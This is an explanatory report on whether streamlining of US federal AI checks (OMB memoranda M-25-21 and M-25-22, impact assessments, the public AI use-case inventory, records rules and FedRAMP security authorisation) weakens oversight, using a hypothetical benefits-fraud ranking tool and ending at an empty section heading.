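# Does streamlined adoption of AI by US federal agencies weaken the oversight that procedure provides?

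## The checks on federal AI and how they were streamlined

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence for routine office work and for decisions that can seriously affect individuals. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs a model that identifies veterans at raised risk of suicide so clinicians can contact them. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, designed a trial in which AI helps decide whether it will pay for certain treatments. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, uses these two cases to show how serious the consequences of a wrong flag can be.

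A check is any required step that examines, records or can stop an agency's use of an AI system. Some checks come from statutes that Congress passed decades before agencies bought machine learning. Others come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind executive agencies. The central memorandum today is M-25-21, OMB director Russell Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

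Since 2025 the administration has sped up, narrowed or waived some of these checks so that agencies can adopt AI sooner. Whether this weakens oversight depends on what each check did, which is easiest to see by following one system through them.

### A fraud-ranking tool, from idea to use

Suppose a benefits agency receives far more claims than its investigators can read. Someone proposes software that scores each claim for the likelihood of fraud and puts the highest-scoring claims at the top of the investigators' pile. The software doesn't reject claims itself, but a claimant near the top may wait longer for money and face questions that other claimants aren't asked.

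If the agency buys the tool, purchasing rules apply first. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), or memorandum M-25-22, directed agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI "in a timely and cost-effective manner". It also aims to keep agencies from depending on a single vendor. If the tool contains a large language model, the kind of text-predicting system behind chatbots, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, also applies. M-26-04 carries out a July 2025 executive order that requires the models agencies buy to prioritize truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

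The tool will read claimants' files, so it needs a security authorisation. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires agencies to protect their information systems in proportion to the risk. Under OMB's Circular A-130, a senior official must sign an authorisation to operate (ATO), accepting the system's security risk, before the system runs. If a vendor hosts the tool in the cloud, it may already have a security review that the agency can reuse from the federal programme FedRAMP, which now offers a faster, more automated path called FedRAMP 20x. OMB notes in M-25-21 that accepting the risk of an AI use does not replace the authorisation of the information system. Nor does that authorisation replace the AI checks, since a secure ranking tool could still flag the wrong people.

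Next, the agency must decide whether the tool is high-impact, meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. M-25-21 lists the detection of fraud against government services among the uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, so the presumption covers the ranking tool. An official can override the presumption by documenting why this use does not fit the category and notifying the Chief AI Officer, who oversees AI adoption and risk at the agency.

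If the tool remains covered, the agency must apply seven safeguards that OMB calls minimum practices. One is an impact assessment, a written study of the tool's purpose, data, likely effects and safeguards that must be completed before deployment. The agency must compare the tool with its current process, describe any data about classes protected by discrimination law, and get comments from an internal reviewer who had no part in building the tool. Someone must then sign to accept the risk. The other practices include testing before launch, monitoring afterward, and a way to appeal.

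Privacy laws require two more documents. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment (PIA), a study of how a system handles personal information. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires a system of records notice (SORN) when an agency keeps files that staff retrieve by a person's name or identifier. A benefits agency will already have such a notice for its claims files. It would have to amend the notice if the ranking tool drew on new categories of records, or if the agency began sending scores to a state police force, for example.

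Whether the public can comment before an agency adopts an AI tool depends on details of the tool's design. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must invite public comment and get OMB's approval before putting the same questions to ten or more people, which matters if the vendor wants to add three boxes to the claim form. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 established notice-and-comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule binds. A tool that only changes the order in which staff review claims is usually exempt, because the Act excludes internal procedure. The Act also exempts rules about benefits, though other statutes and some agencies' own regulations restore the comment requirement. If the agency wanted to suspend payments automatically above a certain score, it would have a harder time arguing that this was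 internal procedure.

The last check is the AI use case inventory, a yearly public list in which agencies describe their AI uses and safeguards. The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) created the inventory and set common principles for trustworthy AI in government. Congress made the inventory law in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses.

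The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum like M-25-21, and it requires each agency to publish a plan for complying with it every two years until 2036. But Congress left most of the content to OMB. OMB can therefore change the classification and the impact assessment, the two checks that deal most directly with whether the ranking tool is fair and accurate, without a vote in Congress, while the privacy notices and the inventory are required by statute. OMB also states that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a claimant has little chance of enforcing it in court.

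### Four things a check can do

A check can lead the agency to discover a problem. For example, a test may show that a tool scores claims from one county twice as high as claims from the next. A check can also give someone the power to stop the system, as when the authorising official can withhold a signature. It can leave a record that an inspector general or a court can use years later. And it can let outsiders contest the plan. A legal aid office may know why honest claimants in that county file odd-looking paperwork, even if the agency doesn't.

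Few checks do all of this. An impact assessment can expose a fault in the data even if nobody outside the agency reads it. An inventory entry doesn't expose faults, but a claimant's lawyer can learn from it that the tool exists and ask about it. On paper, the checks on the ranking tool divide as follows.

| Check | Legal source | What the agency finds out | Who can stop the tool | Record | Can outsiders contest it? |
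|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security authorisation | FISMA, through Circular A-130 | Security weaknesses | The authorising official | Internal file | No |
| High-impact classification | OMB memorandum, under the AI in Government Act | Whether the minimum practices apply | Nobody directly | Public summary if an official takes the tool out | No |
| Impact assessment | The same memorandum | Fitness of the data, likely effects | The official who must sign for the risk | Internal file | No |
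| PIA | E-Government Act | How the tool handles personal information | The reviewing official | Usually public | No formal route |
| SORN | Privacy Act | Little that is new | Nobody directly | Federal Register | Comments on new disclosures |
| Approval of new questions | Paperwork Reduction Act | Need for the questions and the burden they impose | OMB | Public docket | Comments |
| Rulemaking, if any | Administrative Procedure Act | What the public knows and the agency does not | Courts, afterwards | Public docket | Comments, then lawsuits |
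| Inventory entry | Executive Order 13960, Advancing American AI Act | Which AI the agency runs | Nobody | Public list | No formal route |

The checks designed for AI produce most of the information about a tool, but they are mostly closed to outsiders. The checks that are open to outsiders are older and more general, and a tool like this one may never trigger them.

### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

OMB issued its first full set of AI rules in March 2024, under President Biden. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024) sorted consequential uses into "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI and gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to both or stop using the AI. The ranking tool would have counted as rights-impacting, so the agency would also have had to test whether it worked less well for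 some demographic groups, consult the people it affected, and notify claimants when it led to a decision against them. M-24-10 gives "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of such a decision.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind M-24-10 and issued a new one telling OMB to revise both that memorandum and M-24-18, its companion on purchasing. OMB issued the replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, on 3 April 2025. By then M-24-10's minimum practices had been binding for four months, and agencies could ask for an extension of up to a year for a particular use. The effect of the change is therefore hard to measure, because the stricter rules barely had time to produce results.

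The White House (2025) presented the new memoranda as removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and much of M-25-21 reads that way. Agencies "must remove unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that inhibit innovation and responsible adoption. They must also cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept risk. But the memorandum keeps most of the checks that OMB had created a year earlier, including Chief AI Officers, governance boards and the inventory. High-impact systems still need testing, an impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must still stop using high-impact systems that do not comply.

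Observers noticed the overlap at once. Brookings titled its article *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Quinn Anex-Reis of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that there was "more overlap than I expected", and that agencies would probably find a single high-impact category easier to apply than two (IAPP, *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*). Making one determination instead of two reduces an agency's paperwork, and it is hard to see what the public loses from the change.

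Other changes weakened the checks more. OMB dropped the duty to notify people of adverse decisions, the option to refuse an AI-enabled decision, and the specific test for disparities between groups. It also added an exemption for small pilot projects. For the ranking tool, the loss of notice probably matters most. A claimant whom the tool flags still has a right, "when appropriate", to human review and an appeal. But M-25-21 does not require anyone to tell the claimant about the score, and an appeal is less useful to someone who does not know what to challenge. Other law may still require the agency to give reasons for a denial. The revision preserved the agency's own duty to investigate better than it preserved the claimant's ability to contest a decision.

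The standard for waiving a minimum practice has the same wording in both memoranda, although Langevin describes the newer standard as broader and more permissive. A Chief AI Officer may waive a practice if following it would make people's safety or rights less secure on balance, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. Officers may read the same words more generously under a memorandum that urges speed, but showing this would require evidence about actual waivers.

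M-25-21 and M-25-22 appear to still be in force in December 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda showed no successor to either on 9 July, and no later order or memorandum seems to have replaced them. Changes since then have been mostly peripheral. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, put new contract terms for AI into effect on 19 October. According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the terms include changes that industry groups had requested during a public comment period.

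The most visible development is an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a 2018 defence statute, so the ranking tool is subject to the same checks under either name. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies were still writing "AI".

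### Faster, narrower, waived or ignored

"Streamlining" a check means doing it faster, applying it to fewer systems, or formally waiving it. Ignoring a check that still applies is non-compliance, even if the agency's motive was speed.

Doing a check faster is, in principle, the least worrying kind of streamlining. In M-25-21, OMB asks agencies to reuse one another's assessments and to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. Suppose the ranking tool's security review takes ten months, nine of them in a queue. Cutting the queue would not weaken oversight, but cutting the remaining month might weaken it a lot, because that is when somebody looks for security flaws. An outsider could not tell from the signed form which had been cut, because the form would be the same in both cases.

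Narrowing a check works differently, because the systems it no longer covers lose all of its protection. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants, or quality control before a job offer, is probably not high-impact. Yet OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. There is a decent argument for narrowing checks, because reviewers are few and reviewing a harmless scheduling aid leaves them less time for the fraud tool. But an agency decides that a system needs no study before anyone has studied it, so it has to guess what the study would have found.

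An agency that waives a safeguard must document the decision. Its Chief AI Officer must give written reasons based on a risk assessment of that particular system, and cannot delegate the decision. The officer reports each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertifies it every year, and the agency publishes a summary as far as the law allows. If the ranking tool went live without an appeal process under a waiver, these records would not help the claimants, but they would show a member of Congress which official was responsible.

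Non-compliance may leave no record, because nobody made a decision or nobody wrote it down, and it then comes to light only if an auditor or a reporter looks for it. Agencies were also failing to comply well before the 2025 memoranda. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies that had not fully carried out the AI requirements then in force. GAO found that by July 2025 three of the agencies had implemented four recommendations between them, and the other 16 had implemented none. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions that key federal AI authorities required.

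This history makes it hard to assign blame. If the ranking tool had no impact assessment in 2026, the agency might have classified the tool as not high-impact, waived the assessment, or neglected to do it. Streamlining directly explains the first two. It explains neglect only if the pressure to move fast made officials more careless than they already were, which is plausible but needs to be shown case by case. Streamlining could also reduce neglect, since an agency may complete a short assessment where it would have skipped a long one.

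## The public inventory and what it can prove

The inventory is the only check that gives the public a list of AI uses across the civilian government, so much of what outsiders know about the other checks comes from it. For example, the public usually can't read an impact assessment and sees only the agency's own statement in the inventory that one exists. OMB reviews inventory submissions against its list of required fields but does not ask agencies to include the assessment itself.

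### Filling in the form

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set the rules for the latest inventory. Agencies had to send their entries to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post a public version on their websites by 28 January 2026. They had to list AI, whether built or bought, that they were developing, piloting or using, or had retired since the previous inventory. They could leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. They could also withhold an entry from the public if disclosure would conflict with law or government policy, but not to avoid embarrassment or conceal a violation.

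For the fraud-ranking tool, an official would describe the problem, the expected benefits and the tool's outputs, then choose its stage of development, topic and type of AI from menus. The remaining questions depend on the tool's stage and classification. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, used OMB's instructions to work out which questions agencies had to answer for each entry. In 2025 an agency did not have to report how it acquired a tool, or whether the tool involved personal information, until the tool reached a pilot. Nine questions about safeguards, including testing, the impact assessment, monitoring and appeals, applied only to fully deployed tools that the agency classified as high-impact. Officials had to answer only one of the nine in their own words.

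The agency could therefore pilot the ranking tool on real claims without publishing anything about its safeguards. It could also use the finished tool without publishing this information if an official decided that the tool was not high-impact after all.

OMB has rewritten the inventory form every year. It had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Eleven of the 2024 fields were just boxes for explaining an answer of "other" or "no", so the cut to 36 was less drastic than it sounds. Some of the other deleted fields covered duties on notice, opting out and disparities between groups, which M-25-21 had dropped.

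Two deletions from the 2025 form are harder to explain. In 2024 OMB asked whether a tool's documentation, such as its performance figures and intended use, was available for review inside the agency. Only 17.2 per cent of entries reported complete documentation, while 31.9 per cent reported limited documentation and 16.3 per cent none. OMB also asked whether a tool could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60 per cent of the answers were no. M-25-21 still requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but the 2025 form has no question about whether a person is involved before a tool's output takes effect.

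OMB also added questions on operator training and fail-safes, and replaced some free text with menus. Agencies then completed more of the form. Blank answers about who developed a tool fell from about one in five in 2024 to under 3 per cent in 2025. The share of entries that named an AI technique rose from 44.4 per cent in 2023 to 99.3 per cent in 2025 (OMB did not ask in 2024). But the answers became less detailed. In 2023 some officials named a specific method, such as a convolutional neural network, while in 2025 they could only pick a broad label such as "computer vision". Still, the rise in completion is decent evidence that officials comply better with a simpler requirement.

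Even the shorter US form covers more than most governments' registers do. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from registers spanning 72 countries and found that few of the registers covered appeals, risks, legal bases or external evaluation. The US form includes questions about appeals and potential impacts, at least for deployed high-impact tools.

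### How many uses there are

The combined files list 710 uses in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Agencies classified 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact, and Veterans Affairs reported 215 of those, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

GovExec reported that disclosed AI uses grew by 105 per cent in 2025, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the growth at nearly 70 per cent. The two outlets agree on the 2025 count of 3,611 but differ on the count for 2024. GovExec started from 1,757 uses, whereas the combined 2024 file has 2,133 entries, which gives growth of 69 per cent. GovExec did not explain where its lower count came from. It may be from an early version of the 2024 file, before OMB had every agency's entries. If so, 69 per cent is the better figure, because GovExec compared an early count for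 one year with a late count for the next.

Even 69 per cent probably overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it began to list research and development projects that it had previously left out, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. Without NASA, the total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51 per cent. The Department of Energy reported a 330 per cent increase, and it had attributed an earlier jump in 2023 to a clarification of what counts as research. The totals also include tools that agencies have not finished building and, in 2025, tools that they had already retired, which made up roughly 9 per cent of the entries.

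The totals depend heavily on what agencies report. GAO found about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022, but the 2023 file lists only 710. Some of the gap may be uses that agencies did not release to the public, but it is hard to believe that agencies gave up 40 per cent of their AI in a year. The inventories support the claim that agencies now disclose many more uses, and probably have more, but they are not reliable enough to give a precise rate of growth.

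The public inventory also contains little information about the AI that most federal employees use. In 2024 agencies had to state in each entry whether the tool was for one of 19 common commercial uses, such as summarising a long report. For 2025 OMB moved 20 such uses to a separate file, in which each agency answers once for the whole agency. OMB said that reporting every commercial tool individually had become impracticable. This is reasonable, since hundreds of entries about tasks such as sorting email would add little useful information.

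But the separate file collects little detail. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and that the file has no questions about what data staff give it or who oversees its use. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise reports rose from 39.0 to 86.7 per cent, probably partly because the new format's single "yes" is easier to give than a separate entry for each use. Copilot still appears in the main list, where GovExec counted 102 entries that involve some version of it. And agencies must still list any high-impact use individually. If a caseworker started asking Copilot which benefit claims looked dishonest, and relied on the answers, the agency ought to report that use, but someone there would first have to notice it.

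### The same tool, a year later

Readers can tell whether agencies disclose less about their tools than they used to only by comparing entries for the same tool from different years. This is difficult because the 2024 file had no identifier column, and 704 entries in the 2025 file had no identifier. OMB requires agencies to assign identifiers but lets them delete the identifier column from the lists on their own websites.

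Das and colleagues therefore linked the entries themselves. Within each agency, they first paired entries with identical or nearly identical titles, which gave 1,162 links between 2024 and 2025. They scored the remaining possible pairs from 0 to 1 for similarity, with the title counting for 72 per cent of the score, the description for 20 and the bureau for 8. An algorithm then picked the best set of one-to-one pairs, and the first author reviewed the 186 most promising by hand. For example, the author accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same tool, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" as a match. The review added 170 links, for a total of 1,332. The team could follow only 150 uses through all three years.

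The researchers also separated blanks that broke the rules from blanks that the rules allowed, and they compared answers only where an agency had to answer in both years. This is the right comparison, but it shrinks the sample. In both years, agencies had to report how they acquired the tool for 548 of the linked uses, but whether they had done an impact assessment for only 26. So the study is informative about basic descriptions but much less so about changes in safeguards.

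The links cover 62 per cent of the 2024 entries. Agencies may have renamed, merged or split the other tools rather than dropped them. No benchmark exists for testing the matches, and the researchers set the thresholds themselves. False links are probably rare, because most links rest on identical titles. Missing links are a bigger worry, because an agency that renames a tool may well rewrite its description too, and those entries probably changed the most. The study also relies on what agencies wrote about their AI, which may differ from what they did.

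For four basic questions, the researchers counted how many linked uses gained an answer in 2025 and how many lost one.

| Question | Uses required to answer in both years | Gained an answer | Lost an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the agency acquire the tool? | 548 | 116 | 5 |
| Does it involve personal information? | 485 | 102 (100 at Justice) | 90 (76 at Veterans Affairs) |
| What data went into it? | 548 | 140 (105 at Justice) | 46 (34 at Veterans Affairs) |
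| Does it have a security authorisation? | 548 | 110 (105 at Justice) | 89 (84 at Veterans Affairs) |

Across the four questions, the Justice Department accounted for 89 per cent of the gains and Veterans Affairs for 84 per cent of the losses. Justice left the question about personal information blank for every 2024 entry that required an answer, but for none in 2025. Veterans Affairs answered it for nearly all its entries in 2024, but left it blank for all 159 in 2025. This looks like one office in each department deciding how to fill in the form, rather than dozens of separate changes to AI tools.

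The lost information still matters to anyone trying to judge a particular tool. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including laboratory results and medical conditions, and disclosed that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left those answers blank, with no indication that the tool had changed. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the department might be taking as much care as before, but that the missing information gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was.

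Agencies also changed their answers from one year to the next. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported that people could contest the results of its Hurricane Score, a risk score that could lead to stricter or looser requirements for an individual. In 2025 it reported that the law did not allow an appeal. It also stopped mentioning bias as a source of error and no longer listed country of origin among the model's inputs. Das and colleagues found no explanation in the inventory for any of these changes.

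An answer about safeguards can disappear from the inventory because OMB removed the question, because the agency reclassified the tool (44 of 272 linked uses left the top category), because an official left a required box blank, or because the tool itself changed. The latest file looks the same in every case. The first two causes are streamlining and the third is non-compliance, so the total number of missing answers isn't evidence of either. Das and colleagues recommend permanent public identifiers, a log of changed questions, and separate labels for missed answers and for questions that no longer apply. These changes seem unlikely to delay the adoption of a tool, and agencies are already supposed to have the identifiers.

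### The question about security authorisation

In both 2024 and 2025, OMB asked whether each tool had an authorisation to operate. Das and colleagues report that only about 46 per cent of the entries required to answer did so in each year, but their counts for the linked uses imply response rates of about 80 per cent in 2024 and 84 per cent in 2025. Either the unlinked entries had far lower response rates, or the 46 per cent measures something narrower, such as the share of entries that answered yes. It should not be read as the share of federal AI that has passed a security review.

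The Department of the Interior answered yes for 75.4 per cent of its uses in 2024 and no for 88.4 per cent in 2025. Among the linked uses, 52 switched from yes to no, which, taken literally, would mean that dozens of tools lost their security authorisation within a year.

A more mundane explanation is that an authorisation covers an information system, which may contain many applications. Suppose the fraud-ranking tool is a module inside the agency's claims platform, which a senior official authorised in 2021. One employee might answer yes because the platform has an authorisation, while another might answer no because nobody has authorised the module separately. Both answers are defensible, but neither shows whether a security reviewer ever looked at the module. The employee who answers yes could be relying on a review that took place before the module existed, and the one who answers no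 could be describing a module that reviewers examined carefully as part of the platform.

The change in the question's wording doesn't explain Interior's reversal either. In 2024 OMB asked about an authorisation "for an AI system", and in 2025 it asked only about an associated authorisation, which should have made it easier to answer yes. Interior may have changed its process, or someone else may have read the question differently.

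The follow-up question, which asks for the authorised system's name, is more useful because an auditor can use the name to request the file. Agencies had to give a name in both years for 231 linked uses. They did so for 212 and dropped the name in 2025 for the other 19.

### Complete entries and informative ones

Inventories were unreliable well before OMB shortened the form. In December 2023, GAO reported that 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some lacked required items such as the tool's stage of development, and two included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI. In February 2024, GAO found that Homeland Security did not verify whether the tools on its list were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses the department had listed was not AI.

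Homeland Security has since improved, at least by that standard. GAO found in February 2026 that the department's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). That finding did not establish whether the tools were accurate or how they affected people.

Mobile Fortify shows that an agency can answer an inventory question without disclosing much. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the app to send facial images and fingerprints to matching systems that another agency runs. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". It gave no monitoring results and no error rate. It also disclosed that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. An auditor checking only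 for blanks would pass the monitoring answer, but a person the app had misidentified would learn almost nothing from it.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) are much harsher than GAO. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, they argue that Homeland Security and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards of transparency. According to EconoTimes's summary, their complaint is that the public can't assess the risks and effects of specific systems from the entries. This is compatible with GAO's finding, because an agency can complete every field without giving readers enough information to judge a tool. The department also revised its inventory in June and July, so GAO and the critics probably read different versions.

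Thin entries can also make long-standing practices look like new dangers, and readers of the inventory have no easy way to tell the two apart. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) points out that some alarming entries describe old practices. Prisons have used statistics to assign security classifications for decades, though often with biased and ineffective systems, and automated control of nuclear reactors is well studied.

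Some tools never reach the public list. EconoTimes reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had listed in its internal inventory but kept out of public reporting without a formal justification. Other omissions are lawful. The Internal Revenue Service had 126 active uses in June 2025, and GAO found that 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development. A tax agency has good reasons not to explain how it picks returns for audit, and the benefits agency might make the same argument about its fraud-ranking tool. A claimant's lawyer who doesn't find such a tool in the inventory therefore can't conclude that the agency doesn't have one.

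The lawyer could look in other public documents, but they are hard to connect. Lurie and colleagues compared the inventory with system of records notices and with agencies' requests for approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act in *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026), which Das and colleagues describe as the closest precedent for their own study. The lack of permanent identifiers again made the documents hard to match, as did the yearly reporting cycle and differences in what a single document covers. For example, the ranking tool might have its own inventory entry, while the system of records notice describes the whole archive of claims files and the Paperwork Reduction Act request describes a form. A reader would have to guess that all three concern the same software.

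### When using AI leaves a record

The inventory covers tools, but a person challenging a decision usually needs evidence about that decision. If the ranking tool ranked someone's claim first, the claimant's lawyer will want the score and whatever the investigator saw next to it. The Federal Records Act determines whether the agency must keep that information.

The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), which regulates how agencies keep records, addressed this in August 2026 in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which covers prompts, outputs, data, audit trails and software. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that NARA holds that using AI does not "in and of itself" create a federal record. Agencies should keep AI material that staff rely on in making decisions, use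 to conduct official business, circulate to others or put into an agency system. They need not keep material that staff produce for "personal convenience", such as query results they never use or private meeting notes.

On this reading, the ranking tool's scores should count as records because investigators rely on them to decide which claims to open first. The code should count too, if the agency wrote it or had a contractor write it. Commercial products that an agency has not significantly modified, such as ChatGPT, are not records, although a saved prompt may be one. NARA also lists audit trails that an agency "captures and uses" for official business. That wording applies to logs that exist, so an agency that never switched logging on would have none to keep. Under the Act, agencies are also expected to document their decisions, so the agency would still need some account of why it investigated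 the claim, but that account might not mention AI.

NARA leaves each agency to decide which AI materials are records. The answer will often be clear for a purpose-built tool, but it is much less clear when an investigator asks a general chatbot whether a claim looks suspicious, closes the window and opens an investigation. The investigator may think of the exchange as a personal convenience, and if the agency reports its chatbot only in the separate commercial file, the inventory will not show that anyone uses it on claims.

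## Security authorisation

Before the fraud-ranking tool can process a real claim, a senior official has to accept its security risk in writing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies, sets out the procedure for this in its risk management framework. After some preparation, an agency categorises the system, selects security controls, implements them, has someone assess them, decides whether to authorise the system, and then monitors it.

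### From category to signature

To categorise a system, the agency rates how much harm each of three kinds of security failure would do: outsiders reading information they shouldn't see (a loss of confidentiality), someone improperly altering it (a loss of integrity), or the system being down when staff need it (a loss of availability). On the scale described in GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), the rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it could be severe or catastrophic. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. The ranking tool reads claimants' income records and bank details, so it would be rated at least moderate.

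The level determines which controls the agency starts from. NIST publishes a catalogue of controls, ranging from password rules to backup power, and a standard set for each level, which the agency can adjust if it gives reasons. Engineers put the controls in place and describe in a security plan how each one works. An assessor then checks whether the plan is accurate by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing the system, for example by trying to log in with the account of someone who left last year. The assessor reports any weaknesses, and the system's owner commits to dates for fixing them.

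The authorising official reads all this and decides. Staff and contractors can prepare the file, but NIST reserves the decision for a senior government official. That official can sign, sign with conditions or an expiry date, or refuse. If the official refuses, the agency can't launch the tool, or has to switch it off if it is already running. The official usually also has some responsibility for the work that the system supports. The roles are deliberately combined so that the person who benefits from the system answers for a breach, but this often gives the official reasons not to refuse.

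Security settings drift after an official authorises a system, so the official relies on someone to notice later problems. The agency has to keep scanning for weaknesses, collect logs and, if a vendor runs the system, read the vendor's regular security reports. GAO examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that the agencies fully carried out this monitoring for only three of the eight. For two systems, the agency could not show that anyone had reviewed the vendor's reports. One of the two belonged to the State Department, which promised more information but did not send it, and noted that the responsible teams had moved in a reorganisation. The sample is too small to generalise from, and missing documentation doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the reports.

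### One review for many agencies

OMB set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies could share one review of a cloud service instead of each starting from scratch, and Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022. On the older path, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue, a cloud company finds an agency to sponsor it and hires an accredited outside firm to assess the service. The sponsor reviews the results and signs its own authorisation. FedRAMP then does a final review and lists the service on its public Marketplace, and other agencies can use the same package of evidence.

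Those agencies reuse the evidence but make their own decisions. If the ranking tool ran on a FedRAMP-approved service, an official at the benefits agency would still have to authorise its use. The agency would also have to manage its own controls, such as limits on which employees may open claim files.

The older path was very slow. In a review of its year, FedRAMP (2025) wrote that final authorisation had been taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and that only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. Nearly 90 services were waiting when fiscal year 2025 began, and the programme had planned to finish 50. A new company could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it found a sponsor. Many companies built separate government versions of their products, which FedRAMP considered worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. In GAO's *Cloud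 Computing* (2026), officials at 15 of 24 agencies reported difficulty obtaining authorised cloud services.

These delays can themselves harm security, because an agency waiting for a new service keeps using the old one. The case for changing FedRAMP was therefore strong even before the government wanted to buy chatbots quickly.

### What the signature covers

A security authorisation covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. It does not establish that a system is accurate, unbiased or suitable for a particular decision. Integrity here concerns improper changes to information or software, not accuracy. A ranking tool that scores one county's claims twice as high as the next county's could pass every security test, provided that nobody had tampered with it. The authorising official may ask about the difference, but won't find the answer in the security file. This is why OMB treats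 acceptance of AI risk as a separate process in M-25-21.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which is voluntary for companies, covers accuracy and harmful bias as well as security. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper proposing "overlays", which would adapt the existing security catalogue for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. An overlay for predictive models would suit the ranking tool, since an assessor could use it to look for ways that an attacker might corrupt the training data. But an overlay is a set of security controls, so it would not show whether an untampered model treats the two counties fairly.

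A chatbot added to existing software makes it harder to see what an official has accepted. Suppose the claims office has used an authorised suite of email and document software since 2021, and the vendor then adds an assistant that can search any file its user can open. Under FedRAMP's older rules, a significant change like this needed approval in advance. A software trade group complained in 2023 that approval often took 4 to 12 months. In July 2024, under President Biden, OMB told FedRAMP to let companies make changes without seeking approval each time. FedRAMP responded with a procedure that has companies notify their agency customers instead.

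That is sensible for security fixes, which shouldn't wait for months. For the assistant, it means the agency has to notice the change and decide whether to allow it. It has at least become easier to find out what FedRAMP has covered. According to FedRAMP's change log (2026), Marketplace pages began in November 2026 to show the individual services that a certification covers. They also list the outside resources a product depends on and show which of them have FedRAMP certification. A security officer could use these pages to check whether the assistant is covered and whether another company's model processes the prompts.

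The officer would still have work to do inside the agency. The assistant might find a personnel file that was left open to the whole office years ago and did little harm while nobody knew where to look. A security review ought to catch that confidentiality problem. But if a caseworker asks the assistant which claims look dishonest, the suite's 2021 authorisation has no bearing on whether the answers are good.

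### How FedRAMP 20x works

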